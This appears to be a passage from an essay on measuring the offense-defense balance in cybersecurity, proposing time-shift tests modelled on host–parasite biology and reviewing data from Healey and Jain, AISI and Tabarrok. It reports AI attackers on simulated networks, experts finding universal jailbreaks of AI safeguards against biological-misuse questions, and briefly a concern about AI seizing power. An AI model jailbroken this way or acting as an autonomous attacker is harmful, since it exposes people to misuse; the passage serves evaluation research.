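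The final scores are a poor guide to which system was best at finding and fixing flaws. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability. Several rival systems broke down or stopped making progress partway through. Reliability matters to users, but a rival could fix a storage problem and do much better next time.

The challenge also had no attacker who studied the finished patches and looked for ways around them. It measured how quickly defenders could remove known flaws, which is only part of how well they would do against an attacker who adapts.

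### Attacker success as a curve

A better test would vary the defender's effort and report the attacker's success rate at each level. Suppose two AI attackers each succeed 60% of the time on an undefended 32-step range. If a defender catches 1% of one attacker's steps and 5% of the other's, their success rates fall to 43% and 12%. Testing them only on the undefended range would miss that the first attacker is the greater threat to a defended company.

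*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes close to this design. Zheng and Zhu tested their AI attacker against a defender at three strengths on a small simulated network, and it succeeded less often each time the defender got stronger. Its average success rate was 79%, compared with 22% for a system that plans the whole attack in advance. They report that its lead over rival systems grew as the defender got stronger, as one would expect if adapting matters more against a defender that responds.

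But their three levels vary what the defender can see and know, not how much it spends. The step from the weakest to the middle level both removes distracting data and adds detection rules, so the results can't show which change helped. In a fuller design, the tester would:

- start with no defender, then add standard security controls, automated responses and a full-time team, recording the cost of each;
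- let the attacker prepare for each level of defense, and give the defender time to prepare as well;
- separate what the defender does before the attack from what it does during it;
- count partial damage and lost working time as well as complete takeovers;
- repeat the whole test with larger attacker budgets and newer models.

Each curve is a contest success function with the attacker's budget held fixed. A company could use these curves to estimate, for example, how much it must spend to bring an attacker's chance of success below 10%, and whether that amount rises when attackers get a better model.

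The main obstacle is cost. A test needs about 42 runs at each level of defense to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between success rates of 60% and 30%. Testing four levels of defense with three attacker budgets would therefore take about 500 runs, compared with AISI's ten per model. Sperisen and colleagues also warn that tests with active defenders are complex to build and depend on the defenders' skill. AI defenders would make the runs cheaper and easier to repeat, but a few runs with human teams on the same network would still be necessary to check whether the results are similar.

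## Measuring attackers and defenders repeatedly over time

Repeating a test every year doesn't by itself show which side has improved. If attackers succeed 40% of the time in two consecutive years, both sides may have stayed the same, or both may have improved equally. Biologists who study parasites and their hosts deal with the same problem by running a time-shift test, which exposes hosts from one date to parasites from earlier dates, the same date and later dates.

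### Time-shift tests in biology

Microbes suit this test because researchers can freeze them and revive them later. In *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, Buckling and Rainey (2002) let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) evolve together in the laboratory, regularly transferring a sample to fresh food. Phages from two transfers earlier infected the bacteria less well than phages from the same time as the bacteria, and phages from two transfers later infected them better.

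Comparing only same-date pairs could easily have missed this. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that infection rates in such pairs are likely to change little when both sides are adapting, because each side's gains cancel the other's. This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place.

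Newer parasites don't always infect hosts better than older ones. According to *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, short experiments tend to show an arms race, in which bacteria evolve to resist more kinds of phage and phages evolve to infect more kinds of bacteria. But resistance reduces bacteria's fitness more as the race goes on, and over longer periods the pattern shifts to fluctuating selection. Phages then adapt to whichever bacteria are common, those bacteria become rarer, and the phages lose their advantage against them as they adapt to others.

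Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues, in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), found signs of fluctuating selection in a Belgian pond. Water fleas and a bacterium that infects them leave dormant forms in the mud, so each layer preserves hosts and parasites from the same few years. The researchers revived both from layers up to 39 years old and exposed water fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

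| Parasites | Share of water fleas infected |
|---|---|
| From the layer below (older) | 55% |
| From the same layer | 65% |
| From the layer above (newer) | 57% |

The parasites did best against hosts of their own time, which suggests that they were adapting to current hosts and becoming less able to infect earlier ones. In an arms race, the newer parasites should have done best. The evidence is moderate: parasites from the hosts' own layer did better than older ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than newer ones in 11, but the overall effect was barely statistically significant. It was clear in an experiment with three parasite samples from each layer and absent in one with a single sample from each, perhaps because individual parasites vary so much. A security test with only one attacker from each year could miss an effect in the same way.

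The result also depends on how finely researchers divide time. Each layer covered two to four years, or perhaps 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. In Decaestecker and colleagues' computer model, parasites from the hosts' near future were the most infectious when measured generation by generation. When results were averaged over about as many generations as a layer holds, parasites from the same date as the hosts were the most infectious. With averaging over still more generations, the differences disappeared. Yearly security figures could similarly hide a contest in which the lead changes every few months.

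Among water fleas and parasites from the same date in the pond's history, infection rates showed no overall trend. But infected water fleas had fewer and fewer young over time, and the parasite produced more spores in each host. Measuring only how often the parasite infected its host would not have shown this growing harm.

### A time-shift table for security

Suppose a tester has kept the defenses and attackers of three years and runs every combination. The table shows invented rates of successful attack.

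| | 2024 attackers | 2025 attackers | 2026 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 defense | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| 2025 defense | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| 2026 defense | 2% | 10% | 40% |

When the 2025 defense is new, a one-time test against 2024 attackers shows that it cuts their success rate by 75%, from 40% under the old defense to 10%. Testing each year's attackers against that year's defense gives a success rate of 40% in 2024, 2025 and 2026. This flat series doesn't show that the money spent on two years of upgrades was wasted, because 2026 attackers would have succeeded 90% of the time against the 2024 defense.

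The change in the same-year rate from 2024 to 2026 splits into a part due to attackers and a part due to defenders:

$$L(d_{26},a_{26}) - L(d_{24},a_{24}) = \big[L(d_{24},a_{26}) - L(d_{24},a_{24})\big] + \big[L(d_{26},a_{26}) - L(d_{24},a_{26})\big].$$

In percentage points, this is 0 = 50 − 50, but the split depends on which change is counted first. Counting the defense upgrades first gives 0 = −38 + 38, because they cut the 2024 attackers' success rate from 40% to 2%. The upgrades therefore lower the success rate by 38 points for the 2024 attackers and 50 points for the 2026 attackers. A defender deciding whether to keep the upgrades in 2026 needs the 50-point figure, because it now faces the 2026 attackers.

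By the first section's definition, the adapted value of the 2025 defense is zero, because attackers succeeded 40% of the time before it and 40% after they had adapted. This comparison is right if the new defense caused all of the attackers' improvement. If they would have improved just as much anyway, the defense is worth 30 percentage points in 2025, the difference between 70% and 40%. The table can't show which is closer to the truth, because nobody observed how attackers would have developed if the defense had stayed the same.

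The 90% figure has a related weakness. Like the parasites in the pond, attackers who spent 2026 working on 2026 defenses may have forgotten how to attack older ones, and they might do better than 90% after some practice. A tester should give them time to study the old defense before recording a result.

*Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* gives a rule for reading such results. A steady rise in infection from past to future parasites indicates an arms race, while a peak or dip in between indicates fluctuation. Every row of the security table rises steadily, so old attacks gradually become less useful. If a row read 30%, 40%, 30%, a defense could regain some of its value after attackers switched to other attacks, and bringing back retired defenses occasionally might be worthwhile.

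### Healey and Jain's indicators

Most public data on cybersecurity are same-year figures. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) organize these figures to show whether defenders in general are gaining an advantage. Their framework has three parts: threat (what attackers can do and what it costs them), vulnerability (how easy systems are to attack) and consequence (how much harm results). For each part, they list what they would expect to see if defenders were winning, then check whether data from companies such as Mandiant, Veracode, Cobalt and Cyentia move in that direction.

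| Part | Indicator | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Time to detect and eject an intruder | Over 400 days (2011) | About 12 days (2025) |
| Vulnerability | Applications without any of a standard list of serious flaws | 32% (2020) | 52% (2025) |
| Vulnerability | Median time to fix a serious flaw | 112 days (2017) | 37 days (2024) |
| Consequence | Median loss from an incident, with 2008 as 1 | 1 (2008) | 15.2 (2025) |

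Threat and vulnerability have improved, but consequences have become worse. Compared with 2008, a typical company is 3.7 times as likely to have an incident, and the median loss has grown almost eightfold as a share of revenue. The number of ransomware victims was at or near a record in 2024, but the gangs' total revenue fell by 35% because fewer victims paid.

Several explanations could reconcile safer software with larger losses. Attackers may have improved faster than defenders, or companies may now depend more on their computers, so that the same intrusion does more damage. The averages also combine opposite trends. The largest companies have become a third less likely to have an incident since 2008, while small businesses have become twice as likely. Better defenses can also raise the median loss by stopping small attacks and leaving large ones. Healey and Jain expect defensive pressure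 to have a similar effect on attackers, driving out the weakest groups and leaving "fewer but fiercer predators". They conclude that defenders must keep adapting just to keep pace, which they call the Red Queen effect.

Some indicators are ambiguous. Google observed 97 zero-day vulnerabilities in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. *Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024) lists more and costlier zero-days among the signs of successful defense. If companies quickly patch known flaws, attackers have to find or buy unknown ones. But the same rise could mean that attackers have become better at finding flaws, or that defenders have become better at noticing them.

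Prices can help to separate these explanations:

| Why observed zero-days rise | Expected effect on price |
|---|---|
| Fast patching makes old flaws useless | Up |
| More governments and criminals want to buy | Up |
| New tools make flaws easier to find | Down |
| Defenders notice more of the attacks | Little change |

One vendor raised its price for a set of flaws that lets an attacker take over an iPhone without the user clicking anything from $3 million in 2019 to $5 million in 2024. This is evidence that such flaws had not become easier to find. But more buyers could also have pushed the price up, and iPhones may have become harder to attack while other products did not. Healey and colleagues therefore propose a price index for a basket of similar zero-days, like a consumer price index. Such an index would be especially useful now that AI tools find flaws in large numbers, because it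 should fall if those tools make zero-days cheaper for attackers.

The time attackers take to exploit a newly disclosed flaw is another ambiguous indicator. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. Healey and Jain count this as good news because faster patching may have forced attackers to hurry. But an organization that still takes a month to install patches is now more exposed, and Healey and Jain's reading is right only if most potential victims have also started patching faster.

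Schneier (2025), in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, quotes an email in which Healey writes that "trends are what matter, not specifics". Trends are more reliable than single figures when companies count incidents differently. But a trend in same-year data can't separate attackers' progress from defenders', and it may not show either if both sides improve together (the Red Queen effect). Healey and Jain's framework is good for showing whether outcomes are improving, and time-shift tests would help explain why. They plan to follow it with an annual report, but the July 2025 version seems to be the latest.

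### A 40-fold rise in effort

Measuring the effort an attack takes can reveal progress that a success rate misses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two tests of the safeguards on leading AI systems released six months apart. The institute's testers tried to make each system answer questions that could help someone misuse biology. In both cases they found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system and over 7 hours to break the newer one, about 40 times as long.

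Success rates alone would have shown two failures of about the same size. The increase in effort matters because it puts the attack out of reach of people with little time or skill, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. But the figure shouldn't be read as a general rate of progress, for several reasons.

The comparison covers only two systems and one category of request. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended categories, and AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak models for other kinds of harmful request. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and how well it resisted attack. Resistance seemed to depend on how much work the developer had put into safeguards, so later models won't necessarily continue the trend.

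The two times also measure different kinds of work. On the older system, the expert found and applied a public attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. On the newer system, the testers had to develop a new attack. If someone published that attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might also need only minutes. The 40-fold rise is therefore a better guide to how long the first attacker needs than to how long later attackers need.

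Testers learn too, which biases the comparison in the other direction. People who have spent another six months breaking safeguards should be faster, so the recorded times may understate how much harder the second system was to break. Timing each team on an unchanged older system would correct for this. Suppose testers need 10 hours to break an old system one year, and the next year's testers need 5 hours for the same system and 20 for a new one. The recorded time doubled, from 10 hours to 20, but the new system takes the same testers four times as long as the old one.

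### Does the balance rarely change?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that even technological revolutions have barely changed the balance. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per capita vary greatly from year to year but show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. Tabarrok concludes that people who expect AI to upset the balance need strong evidence.

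He thinks one reason for stability is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* suggests another reason, which is that targets can afford to spend more on stopping a new weapon when it threatens more of what they have. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies will buy any effective countermeasure that costs less than their carriers are worth.

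Like the 40%, 40%, 40% in the security table, all of Tabarrok's series compare each period's attackers with that period's defenses, so they can't show how much either side would have gained if the other had not changed. Testing new weapons against old walls would be a fairer way to measure whether technology shifts the balance. Many medieval castles that had withstood earlier siege engines fell to cannon, and builders responded with lower, thicker fortifications. A series that sampled only before cannon and after the new fortifications could look stable.

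Stability can also be expensive. In the carrier example, a navy that bought a $6 billion countermeasure would lose no ships but would still be $6 billion worse off. Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold in total. If defenders needed that increase to keep outcomes the same, the stable outcomes are a reason to keep spending.

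Tabarrok's argument is stronger as a forecast of what happens after both sides have responded. Defenders have repeatedly caught up, and anyone who predicts disaster from a new attack should explain why defenders won't catch up this time. Even so, recent cyber data don't look entirely stable. The measures of consequences that Healey and Jain report have risen steeply since 2008, although Tabarrok judges losses as a share of the economy, and that share can stay small even if losses grow several times over.

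A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that worldwide deaths in war don't measure the offense-defense balance, which is specific to a particular pair of opponents. Theorists expect more wars when attacking is easy but longer ones when defending is easy, so either condition could raise deaths.

The reply also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough, since a people wiped out during a brief period of offensive superiority gain nothing when the balance later returns to normal. Its main concern is whether an AI system could seize power from humanity, but the point applies to any irreversible loss. In the table, a defender that installs each upgrade six months late faces a 70% attack success rate for the first half of 2025 and 40% for the second, an average of 55%. A test every December would still give 40%. A defender facing small frauds can pay for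 the extra losses, but one that a single successful attack would destroy may not survive the first half of the year.

### A protocol for repeated tests

A company, a government or an AI developer could run time-shift tests with mostly existing methods. The first step is to choose the outcome measure before the results come in. Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, recommends that policymakers also say in advance what shape of curve they expect, such as a sharp fall, slower growth, or a fall that levels off once adversaries respond. Supporters of the US military's policy of "defending forward", which disrupts hackers on foreign networks, promised strong results without specifying a curve, which makes it hard to judge whether the policy worked. Healey warns that even a curve of the expected shape shows only correlation.

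The tester then needs a yearly archive of complete working copies of the defense, the attacks used against it and the software both depend on. Replaying a 2024 attack against a 2026 defense shows whether the old method still works, but not whether the attacker could have adapted it. Human attackers can't be frozen for later tests as bacteria can, but AI attackers nearly can if the tester is able to store the model's parameters. A 2024 model can then attack a 2026 defense and adapt with the abilities it had in 2024. This works with open-weight models but may not work with models that a company runs itself and later withdraws. The archive also needs strong protection because someone might steal the working attacks in it.

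Every round also needs new attackers with enough money and time to develop attacks tailored to the current defense, as in the adaptive tests of machine-learning defenses. If the same team returns each year, its results reflect changes in both the defense and the team's own skill. A few returning attackers are useful for measuring how much experience helps. All teams should attack one unchanged older defense so that whoever runs the test can correct for differences in skill. The pond experiments suggest using several independent teams per round, because one team may be unusually good or bad.

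The record should include both sides' effort: hours, computing costs and skills for attackers, and money, staff time and inconvenience to legitimate users for defenders. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a steady success rate reflects a cheap defense against attackers who made little effort or an expensive one against determined attackers. When attackers nearly always succeed, as in AISI's tests, the time they need is more informative than the success rate.

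Testers can keep the number of runs manageable by limiting the archive. If they add one defense and one set of attackers each year, they have $2n-1$ new combinations to test in year $n$. Keeping only the latest three years limits this to five a year. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from 70% takes about 42 runs of each combination, or 210 a year. Distinguishing 10% from 2% takes about 140 runs of each, so a tester on a limited budget should concentrate on recent attackers, whose success rates are higher and matter more.

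Finally, the tester should report durability, the length of time that a defense keeps its value. For the 2025 defense, this means comparing it with the 2024 defense against each year's attackers:

| Attackers | 2024 defense | 2025 defense | Reduction in points | Reduction in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 10% | 30 | 75% |
| 2025 | 70% | 40% | 30 | 43% |
| 2026 | 90% | 70% | 20 | 22% |

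After two years of attacker progress, the defense keeps two thirds of its original effect when measured in percentage points, but less than a third when measured in percent. Someone who chose the measure after seeing these results could call the defense either durable or short-lived. Percentage points are usually better for deciding whether to buy a defense, because they show how many successful attacks it prevents. If each year's version of the attackers made 100 attempts, the 2025 defense would prevent 80 successful attacks in total, compared with 90 if its original effect had lasted.
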